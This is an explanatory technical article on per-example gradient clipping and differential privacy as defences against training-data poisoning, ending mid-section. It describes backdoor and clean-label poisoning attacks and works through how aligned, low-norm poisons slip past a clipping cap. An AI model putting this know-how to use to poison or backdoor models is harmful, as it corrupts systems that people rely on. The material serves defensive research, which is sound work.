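# Capping per-example gradients as a defence against data poisoning, and its origin in differential privacy

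## How one training example moves a model, and what a cap on its gradient does

Per-example gradient clipping limits how much any single training example can change a machine-learning model in one training step. Privacy researchers introduced it to stop a trained model from revealing too much about any one record in its training data. Security researchers later tried it as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training set. Limiting the influence of every example also limits the influence of a malicious one. How much this protects the model depends on the arithmetic of a training step.

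### Gradient descent on batches

A model such as a neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small laboratory model has thousands and a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a score that is high when the model's answer on an example is far from the right one. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so the training software moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way, computes a new gradient, and repeats, a process called gradient descent.

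The trainer has to choose how many examples to use for each step. As the tutorial *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) explains, using the whole dataset means computing on every example, perhaps 60,000 images, before the parameters move at all. Using one example makes the step cheap but noisy, since the gradient of one example shows how to reduce the error on that example only and may increase the error on others. Most training takes a middle course and averages over a batch, a small random group of examples. With a batch of B examples and a learning rate η (a small number that sets the size of the steps), the update is

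new parameters = old parameters − (η/B) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

where g₁ is the gradient of the loss on the first example alone, g₂ on the second, and so on. These are the per-example gradients. Writing the step this way involves no approximation, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, a fact that *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) gives as the reason batches work at all. For the study of poisoning it has a further use: the direct contribution of any one example to the step is exactly its own gradient times η/B.

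A gradient has a direction and a length. The usual measure of length is the ℓ2 norm, written ||g||, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In a model with two parameters, for example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5. Examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to produce longer gradients than those it already handles well.

In ordinary training, one very large per-example gradient can go unnoticed. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* that practitioners typically inspect the length of the whole batch's gradient, which is a sum of the per-example gradients. Goodfellow (2015) noted in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* that most software frameworks of the time could not supply gradients for individual examples in a batch.

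### Three kinds of poisoning

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker chooses the poisoned examples, their number and the stage at which they enter the data, but cannot directly change the model, its parameters or the training procedure. The attacker therefore influences training only through the gradients of the poisoned examples, which the victim's software computes and adds to the sum with all the others.

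Some attackers only want the model to fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these indiscriminate attacks "availability" poisoning because they degrade a model until nobody can use it. In an early case, researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these emails began to classify legitimate mail as spam.

A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged, which makes the attack much harder to spot. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made poisons from innocuous-looking, correctly labelled pictures of frogs. A single poison was enough to control the answer on one test image when the victim was adapting an already trained network to a new task, but the attack took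 about 50 poisons when the victim trained the whole network.

In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves whenever a trigger appears in the input. The first such attack, BadNets, dates from 2017. According to NIST, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the attackers' choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and assigned any image with the patch to it.

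### The cap

Per-example clipping sets a cap C, the largest length that a per-example gradient may have. Before adding up the batch, the software replaces each gradient g with

g × min(1, C/||g||)

If g is no longer than C, the factor is 1 and g is unchanged. If g is longer, the factor shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient always keeps its direction, as *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) stresses. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, write the same operation as dividing g by max(1, ||g||/C). They needed a cap because a neural network's gradients have no length limit set in advance.

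Some methods cap parts of the gradient separately. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) also clips each layer of the network separately, because the layers can have updates of very different lengths. If each of m layers gets a cap of C/√m, the length of the whole update still cannot exceed C. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) truncates every entry of the gradient to lie between −κ and κ, which suits its method of proof. Both variants can change a gradient's direction as well as shorten it. For example, truncation at κ = 1 turns (3, 4) into (1, 1).

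Whole-batch clipping, a different practice with a similar name, applies the formula once, to the average gradient of the batch. It is routine in the training of large models. The language models in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), from 30 million to 600 million parameters, were all trained with a limit of 1.0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the same limit in a standard training script, to handle occasional large gradients without slowing down normal steps. But in one set of runs in *RMNP* (2026), a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with the AdamW optimizer, hit the limit at every step.

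Whole-batch clipping multiplies the entire sum of gradients by one factor, so every example keeps the same share of the step. Suppose 99 clean gradients of length 1 all point the same way, and one poisoned gradient of length 1,000 points the opposite way. The average is (99 − 1,000)/100, or 9.01 in the poison's direction. A whole-batch limit of 1 shortens that to 1, still in the poison's direction. Capping each gradient at 1 before averaging gives (99 − 1)/100, or 0.98 in the clean direction. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging usually suffices when privacy is not the goal, and it does suffice for keeping training stable. But without more detail, a report that a model "used gradient clipping" is not evidence of protection against poisoning.

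### How far poisons can move the model in one step

With the cap in place, a short calculation limits the damage. Suppose the software caps every per-example gradient at C, adds them up and multiplies the sum by η/B, where B is a fixed number. An attacker now adds k poisons to the batch. The sum gains k vectors, each no longer than C, and since the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths, the total shifts by at most kC. After the step, the parameters are therefore at most

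η × k × C / B

away from where they would have been without the poisons.

If the attacker replaces k clean examples instead, the sum also loses k vectors of length up to C. In the worst case, each poison's gradient points exactly opposite to that of the example it replaced, so each swap moves the sum by 2C and the bound doubles to 2ηkC/B. With η = 0.1, B = 100 and C = 1, one added poison can shift the parameters by at most 0.001, and ten replacements by at most 0.02.

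Abadi and colleagues select each example at random with a set probability, so the number in a batch varies, but they always divide by the same group size. If they divided by the actual number instead, adding an example with gradient g to a batch of n would also reduce the weight of the others. The average would change by (g − old average)/(n + 1), whose length can reach 2C/(n + 1). McMahan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training that caps each user's whole update, and their bound for a varying divisor has an extra factor of two.

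Sosnin and colleagues point out that without a cap, one arbitrary data point can have an unlimited effect on the gradient, so no finite range is sure to contain the next set of parameters. Once they truncate each entry of each example's gradient at κ, adding n arbitrary examples can shift each entry of the batch's summed gradient by at most nκ.

The number k in these formulas counts the poisons in the current batch. If 500 of 50,000 training examples are poisons and batches have 100 examples, the average batch contains one poison, though some will contain three or four by chance. The formulas assume plain gradient descent. Adam and similar optimizers, which train most language models, rescale each entry of the average gradient according to its past size. With these optimizers, the cap still limits how far a poison can shift the average gradient, but the parameters may move further than ηkC/B.

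A more serious restriction is that the bound covers only one step. After that step, the poisoned model and its clean counterpart have slightly different parameters, so even the clean examples produce different gradients in the two runs, and the gap can compound. Even if the gaps from each step only added up, 10,000 steps with one poisoned example in each would turn a gap of 0.001 into one of 10.

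### A worked example

Early in training, the gradients of clean examples mostly point the same way, because the model still has to learn what those examples have in common. Suppose that in a batch of 100, 99 clean gradients of length 1 all point the same way, and one poisoned example's gradient, of length 50, points the opposite way. Without a cap, the sum has length 49 instead of the 99 from the clean examples alone, so one example has cancelled about half the step. If its gradient were longer than 99, it would reverse the step. With a cap of C = 1, the poisoned gradient is shortened to length 1 and the sum has length 98.

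The cap handles this case best, and the case is realistic to the extent that Hong and colleagues measured longer gradients on poisoned examples than on clean ones. But a poison's gradient does not have to be long. If a batch contains 90 clean gradients of length 1 and ten poisoned gradients of length 1 that point against them, the sum is 80 with or without the cap. A tighter cap does not help, because C = 0.5 halves every gradient and reduces the sum to 40. The step keeps the same direction, and doubling the learning rate would restore its size. Clipping can reduce a poison's share of the step only if the poison's gradient is longer than the clean ones. Hong and colleagues similarly conclude that several poisons used at once can have enough combined influence for an attack to succeed, however small the cap on each.

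At this stage the ten poisons do little harm. They shorten the step somewhat, but it still goes the right way because the clean examples agree. That agreement does not last. As the model learns what the examples have in common, their gradients become increasingly particular to each example and pull in different directions. Suppose the 90 clean gradients still have length 1 each but largely cancel, so that their sum is only 4.5. Ten aligned poisons sum to 10, so the step now goes 5.5 in the attacker's direction. Five poisons would have been enough to turn it that way. The cap again changes nothing, because no gradient in the batch is longer than 1.

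This much cancellation is common, at least for image classifiers. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) measured the gradient noise scale. Its simple form is the variance of the per-example gradients, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of their mean. In the example, the typical length is 1 and the mean has length 4.5/90 = 0.05, so the noise scale is (1 − 0.0025)/0.0025, about 400. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, McCandlish and colleagues found values from 2,000 to 100,000 in the main phase of training, and higher values at the end. At 2,000 the mean gradient is roughly 1/45 as long as a typical per-example gradient, and at 100,000 roughly 1/300. They attribute the noise scale's growth during training to the mean shrinking as the loss approaches its minimum while the spread stays about the same.

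The timing is less clear for language models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) tracks a related quantity in the OLMo models, the batch size beyond which training starts to waste data. It starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, which suggests that strong cancellation could begin fairly early and persist for most of the run. This inference is loose because the simple noise scale and this batch size are not interchangeable. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the noise scale can underestimate the batch size by orders of magnitude and follow a different trend.

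The figure of 4.5 is also an average over many batches. In any one batch, the 90 clean gradients add a random component, about 9.5 long in this example, which is nearly as large as the push from the poisons. That component points in a different direction in each batch and mostly averages out, whereas aligned poisons push in the same direction every time they appear, so their advantage builds up over many steps. The poisons' gradients shrink as the model comes to fit them, but by then the attack has largely succeeded.

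A fixed cap can also become looser relative to the clean gradients, because they tend to get shorter as the model learns. Suppose they fall to a length of 0.1 while C stays at 1. Then 90 clean gradients sum to a length of at most 9, even if they all point the same way, but ten poisoned gradients at the cap can sum to 10.

The cap limits the size of each example's contribution, but the attacker can still choose the direction of the poisons' contributions and, with enough access to the data, the number of poisons. Direction may matter most in backdoor attacks. Clean images do not carry the trigger patch, so their gradients do little to oppose a link between the patch and the attacker's label. Many small steps in the same direction may therefore be enough to create that link.

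## Why gradients were first capped for privacy

A trained model can reveal the records it learned from. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) points out that the median of a dataset is usually someone's actual data point, so publishing the median may reveal that person's value. A support vector machine, a type of classifier, is often given as a list of exact training points. Neural networks reveal records less directly, but Abadi and colleagues cite an attack that recovered images from a facial-recognition system by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Membership inference, a more modest attack, is an attempt to tell only whether a particular record was in the training data, but even that is damaging if the data came from, say, an addiction clinic.

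Abadi and colleagues wanted to protect against an adversary who knows the whole training procedure and can read the model's parameters, since a model that runs on a phone can be inspected. They also allowed for an adversary who controls some or all of the other training records, which can happen when the data is crowdsourced. Their threat model therefore already included malicious training data, but they were protecting the privacy of the one honest record rather than the model.

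### Differential privacy

Their standard of protection was differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors proposed in 2006. Under this standard, every possible outcome of training must be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Formally, let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

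Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose a model trained without a certain record has a 10% chance of some embarrassing behaviour. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so adding the record can raise the chance to about 11%, plus δ. With ε = 1, the ceiling is about 27%, plus δ. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, which gives no useful ceiling for this behaviour, though it still limits the chance of much rarer ones.

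The same factor limits membership inference. According to *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), the rate at which an attack correctly identifies members can be at most roughly e^ε times the rate at which it wrongly flags outsiders. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can catch at most about 2.7% of members. Bassily and colleagues consider the guarantee meaningful when ε is below 1. Abadi and colleagues accepted "single-digit" values, up to 8 in their main experiments.

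The δ term allows for rare failures and must be tiny. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. With 60,000 records and δ = 1/60,000, it would expose one person on average. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records, and they used 0.00001 for a dataset of 60,000.

### Why the noise needs a cap

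A private procedure hides a record by adding enough random noise to its result to mask the record's effect. To choose how much noise to add, the designer has to know the computation's sensitivity, which is the largest change in the result that one record can cause, over all possible datasets. A count of diabetic patients has sensitivity 1. The sum of their incomes has no finite sensitivity, because incomes have no upper limit. But if the analyst first lowers every income above 200,000 to 200,000, adding a patient can change the sum by at most 200,000, and the analyst knows how much noise to add.

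The usual noise for model training is Gaussian, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity. For a single release with ε below 1, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7, so the noise's standard deviation is almost ten times the largest effect any one record could have.

Abadi and colleagues added noise to the gradients during training, where each record contributes directly through its own gradient. Training the model normally and adding noise to the final parameters might seem simpler, but they rejected this because nobody has a useful general bound on how much a neural network's final parameters depend on one record, and noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless.

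Ordinary gradients have no length limit either, so earlier researchers assumed one. Bassily and colleagues assumed that the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and L-Lipschitz. L-Lipschitz means that moving the parameters by some distance changes the loss on any one example by at most L times that distance. No per-example gradient can then be longer than L, so they set the noise in proportion to L. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate also assumed a limit on gradient length for their 2013 method, which used each record in only one batch.

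For simple models, the assumption is easy to satisfy. In a support vector machine, L is the length of the longest input, so rescaling the data is enough. But in a neural network, the gradient for one layer also depends on the weights in the other layers, which change during training, so rescaling the inputs cannot set a limit in advance.

Abadi and colleagues enforced the limit instead of assuming it, by capping each per-example gradient at C, which gives the sum of the gradients a sensitivity of C. *Duet* (2019) presents a programming language that checks privacy guarantees automatically. The language relies on the same step, and allows the gradient function to have unbounded sensitivity as long as the program clips each output before averaging. Some papers define differential privacy by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. This doubles the sensitivity, so values of ε from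 different papers are not always comparable.

### Training with DP-SGD

The resulting algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. With N training records and an intended batch size of B, each step goes as follows:

1. Select each record independently with probability q = B/N.
2. Compute the gradient of each selected record separately.
3. Cap each gradient at C.
4. Add the gradients together.
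5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum, drawing a separate random number for each parameter.
6. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters.
7. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

The number σ is the noise multiplier. Suppose C = 1, σ = 4 and B = 600. One record can move the sum by at most 1, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4, so the record's presence is hard to detect. If the gradients of all 600 records point the same way, they can move the sum by 600, far more than the noise in that direction.

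The noise as a whole is still large. In a network with 70,000 parameters, its typical length is 4 × √70,000, or about 1,060, which is longer than the sum of 600 capped gradients could ever be. Training can still work because the noise is spread over 70,000 directions and changes direction at every step. The part that the clean gradients share builds up over many steps, while the noise mostly averages out.

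Selecting records at random also protects privacy. If each record has probability q = 0.01 of being used in a step, it is left out of about 99% of steps, and an observer cannot tell which ones. This reduces the privacy loss from each step roughly in proportion to q. The proof by Abadi and colleagues assumes that records are selected independently, but for efficiency they describe shuffling the records and dividing them into batches. That procedure differs slightly from the one in the proof, so the proven ε does not strictly apply to it.

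Each step reveals a little, and training takes thousands of steps. If every step is differentially private with ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 100 after 10,000 steps, which is worthless as a guarantee. That total is for the worst case, in which every step gives the observer as much evidence as possible, always pointing the same way. But the noise makes the record look present at some steps and absent at others, so much of the evidence cancels. The "strong composition" theorem that Bassily and colleagues use accounts for this, and gives a total of about 5.8 for the same 10,000 steps if a δ of 0.00001 is allowed.

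Abadi and colleagues did considerably better with a method they call the moments accountant. It works from the exact distribution of the evidence that each step gives, for this type of noise and this type of sampling, and converts to ε only at the end. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the total after 10,000 steps is 1.26, compared with 9.34 under strong composition. After 40,000 steps it is 2.55, compared with 24.22. Four times as many steps roughly double ε, as their theorem leads one to expect: within its range, ε grows in proportion to

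q × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / σ

where T is the number of steps. The guarantee holds even against someone who sees the parameters after every step.

### Choosing the cap

The choice of the cap C affects accuracy, and privacy alone does not determine it. For example, if two records have gradients of length 1 pointing left and a third has a gradient of length 10 pointing right, the sum is 8 to the right. Setting C = 1 shortens the third gradient to length 1, so the sum becomes 1 to the left. This change helps if the third record is poisoned, but it moves the model in the wrong direction if the record is a rare but genuine case.

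A high cap avoids this distortion but adds more noise, since the noise has standard deviation σC. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) also considers the stability of training, because C interacts with the learning rate and the network's design. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training, which shortens about half of them. In their tests, they used a cap of 4 on each layer's gradients for handwritten digits and a cap of 3 for small colour photographs.

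More data does not always remove the distortion. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* (2025) reports that in logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, clipping makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning they can settle on wrong values no matter how many records are used. The paper instead recommends Mallows weights, which come from robust statistics and give less weight to records with extreme inputs. Other methods keep the cap but adjust it during training, which *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) describes as a way to make the result less sensitive to the cap's initial value.

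The median rule appeals to a defender because a few enormous gradients barely move the median. Otherwise it has little to do with poisoning. It balances distortion against noise, and a defender who adds no noise has only the distortion to worry about. The best cap against poisoning could well be lower or higher than the median.

### Privacy without noise, and what ε leaves out

A cap without noise gives no differential privacy. If the batches come in a fixed order and no noise is added, each dataset produces exactly one final model, and adding a record generally changes that model slightly. Let S contain only the model trained without the added record. The probability of getting that model is 1 without the record and 0 with it, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which fails for every δ below 1. An adversary who knows all the other records and the batch order could train both models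 and see which one matches the final model. Choosing batches at random helps little, because over many passes the record will almost certainly be used at some point and affect the model. *Synthetic Data Generation and Differential Privacy using Tensor Networks' Matrix Product States* (2025) treats clipping as necessary for privacy but not sufficient.

Clipping can still weaken real attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) tested a strong attack on image classifiers and found that clipping alone, with no noise, weakened it significantly. With the higher caps, adding a very small amount of noise made the attack no better than guessing, even though the provable ε was still very large. A defence can therefore work against known attacks even when its provable guarantee is weak, though a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

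In DP-SGD, ε depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and the chosen δ, but not on C. With C = 4 and σ = 4, one record can shift the sum by up to 4, and the noise has standard deviation 16. With C = 2 and the same σ, the maximum shift is 2 and the standard deviation is 8. The record is equally well hidden in both cases, and after 10,000 steps at q = 0.01 both models have ε = 1.26. Lowering C to 2 while keeping the standard deviation at 16 would reduce ε, because σ would double to 8.

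At a given learning rate, though, halving C halves the most that one example can move the parameters in a step. Two models with the same ε can therefore differ greatly in how far a poison can move them. The maximum pull is the same in both relative to the noise, but it may differ relative to the clean gradients, depending on how many clean gradients the lower cap also shortens. A paper that tests private training against poisoning needs to report C and the learning rate as well as ε.

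### The older link with robust statistics

The idea of limiting any one record's effect is older than differential privacy. Since the 1960s, robust statistics has studied estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is wrong. One of its main tools is the influence function, which measures how fast an estimate shifts as a tiny share of the data moves to some point x. As x gets more extreme, the influence grows without limit for the mean but normally stays bounded for the median.

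Per-example clipping can reproduce a classic estimator that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Suppose we use gradient descent to find the value θ that minimises the sum of ½(θ − x)² over the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The gradient for each number is θ − x, and the descent ends where the five gradients sum to zero, at the mean, 22. If each gradient is capped at 2, they sum to zero at θ = 3 instead, where they are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the last shortened from −97. Replacing the 100 with a million would not change this result. With a very high cap the estimator equals the mean, and as the cap falls it approaches the median. A deep network has no such simple solution, because its loss has many low points and the cap affects which one training reaches.

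Dwork and Lei used robust estimators to build private ones in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (2009). If one record can barely move an estimate, a little noise is enough to hide that record. This was difficult because theorems about robustness assume the data come from a reasonably well-behaved distribution, while a privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset.

They got around this with a method called Propose-Test-Release. To publish the spread of a dataset, for example, the algorithm computes how many records would have to change to move the spread out of a narrow band. It adds noise to that count and publishes a noisy value for the spread only if the noisy count is high enough. With 10,000 records, the band is about 11% wide and the noisy count must exceed about 86.

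More recent theorems connect the two fields in both directions. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, start with a private procedure that fails to give a good answer with probability at most β. Changing one record can multiply the failure probability by at most e^ε and add at most δ. After k changes, it is at most

e^(kε) × (β + kδ)

This is an application of group privacy, the weaker guarantee that covers several records changed together. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.000001 and δ = 0, the chance of failure after 100 changes is at most about 2%. With δ = 0.00001, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. For an algorithm to tolerate corruption of a fixed share of the data, β and δ must both shrink exponentially as the dataset grows. Georgiev and Hopkins note that δ is conventionally much larger. Rerunning a private algorithm to make failure less likely is not a simple fix, because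 each run leaks more information.

Deriving privacy from robustness is less obvious. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) starts with any robust estimator and scores each candidate answer by the smallest number of records that would have to change for the estimator to land near it. The method then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score). Changing one record changes each score by at most 1, which makes the choice private. If the estimator is robust, answers far from the truth have high scores, so each is unlikely to be picked. With ε = 0.5, an answer with a score of 40 gets about two billionths of the weight of an answer with a score of zero. Wrong answers far outnumber right ones, especially in high dimensions, so the method needs enough records to keep their combined probability small.

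For several standard problems, such as estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution, this recipe needs close to the fewest records possible for any private method. Its general form can be too slow to be practical, but Hopkins and colleagues found versions for Gaussian means and covariances that run in polynomial time. They also found that the recipe uses more records than necessary when error is measured as the largest error in any single coordinate. In that case, a tailored analysis reduces one term in the number of records required from order d to order d^(2/3), where d is the number of dimensions.

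Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) independently arrived at the same construction in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. They showed that, for estimates of a single number, the best error under ε-differential privacy matches the best error achievable when an adversary can corrupt about 1/ε records, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.1, that means roughly ten records, which is very few by the standards of robust statistics, where the aim is often to tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of the data. In higher dimensions, the gap between the two errors can grow with the number of dimensions. Asi and colleagues explain that privacy is stricter in other ways. It has to hold around every possible dataset, and it limits how far the whole distribution of outputs can change, not just the distance between two answers.

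Researchers still use both directions, most recently for Bayesian estimation in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026). But these results mainly concern statistical estimation, where the honest records are drawn independently from a known type of distribution and the goal is to estimate a quantity such as its mean. They do not show that a deep network trained with DP-SGD resists poisoning. Applying the scoring method to a network would require computing how many training records must change before training produces some other given network, which nobody can do at a realistic scale.

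The inequality from Georgiev and Hopkins applies to any differentially private procedure, including DP-SGD, but at the settings people use it covers only a small number of changed records. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it guarantees nothing once ten records have changed, even if training on clean data almost never fails.

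## What a privacy guarantee proves about poisoning

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but an attacker usually controls several. Group privacy extends the guarantee to k changed records, as in the inequality from Georgiev and Hopkins. A tighter version takes into account that each change inflates only the δ terms from the changes before it. An outcome with probability p on the clean data can then reach at most

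e^(kε) × p + δ_k

after k changes, where

δ_k = δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) states group privacy in this form. Georgiev and Hopkins multiply every δ by the full e^(kε), so their version fails at ten records when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. With the tighter version, δ_k is still only 0.13 at ten records, but it reaches 0.95 at 12 and 2.6 at 13, where it no longer limits a probability because it is above 1.

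Suppose a classifier trained on clean data has a 1% chance of mistaking a certain stop sign for a speed-limit sign. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. With ε = 1, the factor e^10 is about 22,000, so the upper bound for a 1% risk exceeds 100% and is not useful. The bound is still useful for very rare outcomes, such as a one-in-a-million risk, which ten poisoned examples can raise to at most about 15%. About 13 percentage points of that come from δ_k.

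These ceilings hold for every possible choice of poisons, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a defence's success against known attacks doesn't guarantee that it will stop new ones.

### A floor under the attacker's cost

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to derive a limit on how well an attack can succeed. Their attacker sees the whole training set and knows the learning algorithm, including how it generates its noise, but not the random numbers it will use. The attacker may alter, add or delete up to k records.

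A cost function C gives every possible trained model a number, which is lower the closer the model is to what the attacker wants. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimise J(D), the average of C over the models that training on dataset D can produce. An attacker who wants the model to have particular parameters can set C to half the squared distance from them. For an attack on one test image, C can be 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise, so J(D) is the probability of a correct classification.

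If C is never negative and δ = 0, then for any dataset D′ that differs from D in at most k records,

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(D)

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that shows, for each number a, the probability that the quantity exceeds a. The models with a cost above a form one set of outcomes, so by the privacy guarantee, the probability of that set under the clean data is at most e^ε times its probability after one record has changed. This holds for every a, so the average cost J(D) is at most e^ε times the average cost after one change. Repeating the argument k times gives the theorem.

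For example, if a private model has a 90% chance of classifying an image correctly and ε = 0.1, ten poisons cannot reduce that chance below 33%. Similarly, if an attacker wants to make a loss as large as possible, k poisons can multiply the average loss by at most e^(kε).

Rearranging the theorem gives the number of records an attacker needs. To cut the cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least

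ln(τ)/ε

records, rounded up. For a tenfold cut, that means 24 records at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8. These are minimums, and a real attack may need many more. But at ε = 8, a common setting for private deep learning, the theorem does not exclude the possibility that a single record ruins the model's answer on a chosen input.

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. An attacker who controls 24 of 60,000 records has only 0.04% of the data, and many attacks use more than that. ε would have to be about 0.014 or less to guarantee that 50 poisons, about the number in the larger attack by Shafahi and colleagues, cannot cut the cost by more than half.

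When δ is above zero, Ma and colleagues also need the cost to have a maximum. If that maximum is 1, their bound becomes

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) × (J(D) − δ_k)

or zero, if the bracket is negative. With δ = 0, the theorem rules out a cost of exactly zero unless the cost was already zero on clean data. With any positive δ, that protection ends after a finite number of changes, which is 13 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 even if the cost starts at its maximum. In practice ε usually does the damage first. Ten records at ε = 1 already allow the cost to fall to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, with or without δ.

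### How close real attacks came

Ma and colleagues then attacked private versions of logistic regression and ridge regression (a method for predicting numbers). They used two privacy methods other than DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss before training, and output perturbation trains normally and adds noise to the finished parameters. The theorem applies to all of these methods, but the experiments provide little direct evidence about capped gradients.

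The attack used gradient descent to change the training records instead of the model. At each iteration, it drew noise, calculated how a small shift in each chosen record would change the attacker's loss on the resulting model, and moved the records in the direction that lowered that loss. If a record left the normal range of the data, the attack moved it back, because extreme values are easy to spot. The best way to choose which k records to poison was generally to let all of them move, with a penalty for moving, and then pick the k that had moved farthest.

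One attack tried to push a model's parameters towards a target, using 317 artificial data points and ε = 0.1. Altering ten points left the attacker's average loss at 3.43, and altering all 317 reduced it to 1.20. Another attack, also with ε = 0.1, used medical data on the spines of 310 patients and tried to make the model classify a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. With up to 100 altered records, it brought the average loss on the attacker's labels below 0.69, the loss from giving both labels equal probability. A third attack altered 100 records in data on 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, and substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines.

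The attacks grew stronger with more poisoned points and weaker privacy, as the theorem suggests, but fell well short of what it allows. When an attacker alters all 317 artificial points, the theorem allows the cost to fall by a factor of e^31.7, or about 60 trillion. The attack only reduced it to about a third of its level with ten altered points.

Ma and colleagues suggest that their attack may have been too weak, or that the bound may be loose because it is based only on the privacy guarantee and not on how the victim learns. The bound is certainly loose for the attack on the parameters, because the noise scatters them and keeps them, on average, some distance from the target whatever the training data. Private learners may therefore be considerably more robust than the theorem guarantees, but we can't tell how much more from the failure of one attack.

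### From an average to a single prediction

A user who relies on one prediction may want the stronger assurance that no attacker changed it by tampering with up to k training records. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) derived such certificates from differential privacy in *Enhancing the Antidote*. They trained many private models on the same data, each with fresh randomness, and took a vote among them.

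Let p₁ be the probability that a newly trained model votes for the leading class, and p₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up. Leaving δ aside, k changes can reduce p₁ to no less than e^(−kε) × p₁ and raise p₂ to no more than e^(kε) × p₂. The leading class is sure to stay ahead as long as

k < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε)

If 90% of models predict "cat" and 5% predict "dog", the certificate covers 14 changed records at ε = 0.1, one at ε = 1, and none at ε = 8.

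The calculation can start from the defender's actual dataset, even if it already contains poisoned records. If the attacker changed at most k records, the clean dataset is within k changes of this one, so models trained on the clean data would have produced the same winner.

The certificate applies to the models' combined vote, not to any one model. Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models for MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and another 1,000 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained 500 models, each on 10,000 images. They acknowledge that training so many models would probably restrict the method to systems where poisoning is a particular concern.

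A finite number of votes also gives only estimates of p₁ and p₂, so Liu and colleagues used cautious estimates with a 0.1% chance of error. At that confidence level, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models shows only that p₁ is above about 99.3%. With ε = 1, the formula then certifies robustness to at most two changed records. Certifying more changes at ordinary privacy settings requires a better form of group privacy.

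### An error in the tighter bound

General group privacy assumes that each change does the greatest possible damage on top of all the others. In DP-SGD, though, most batches contain no poisons at all. If each record enters a batch with probability q, then at least one of r poisons is present with probability

1 − (1 − q)^r

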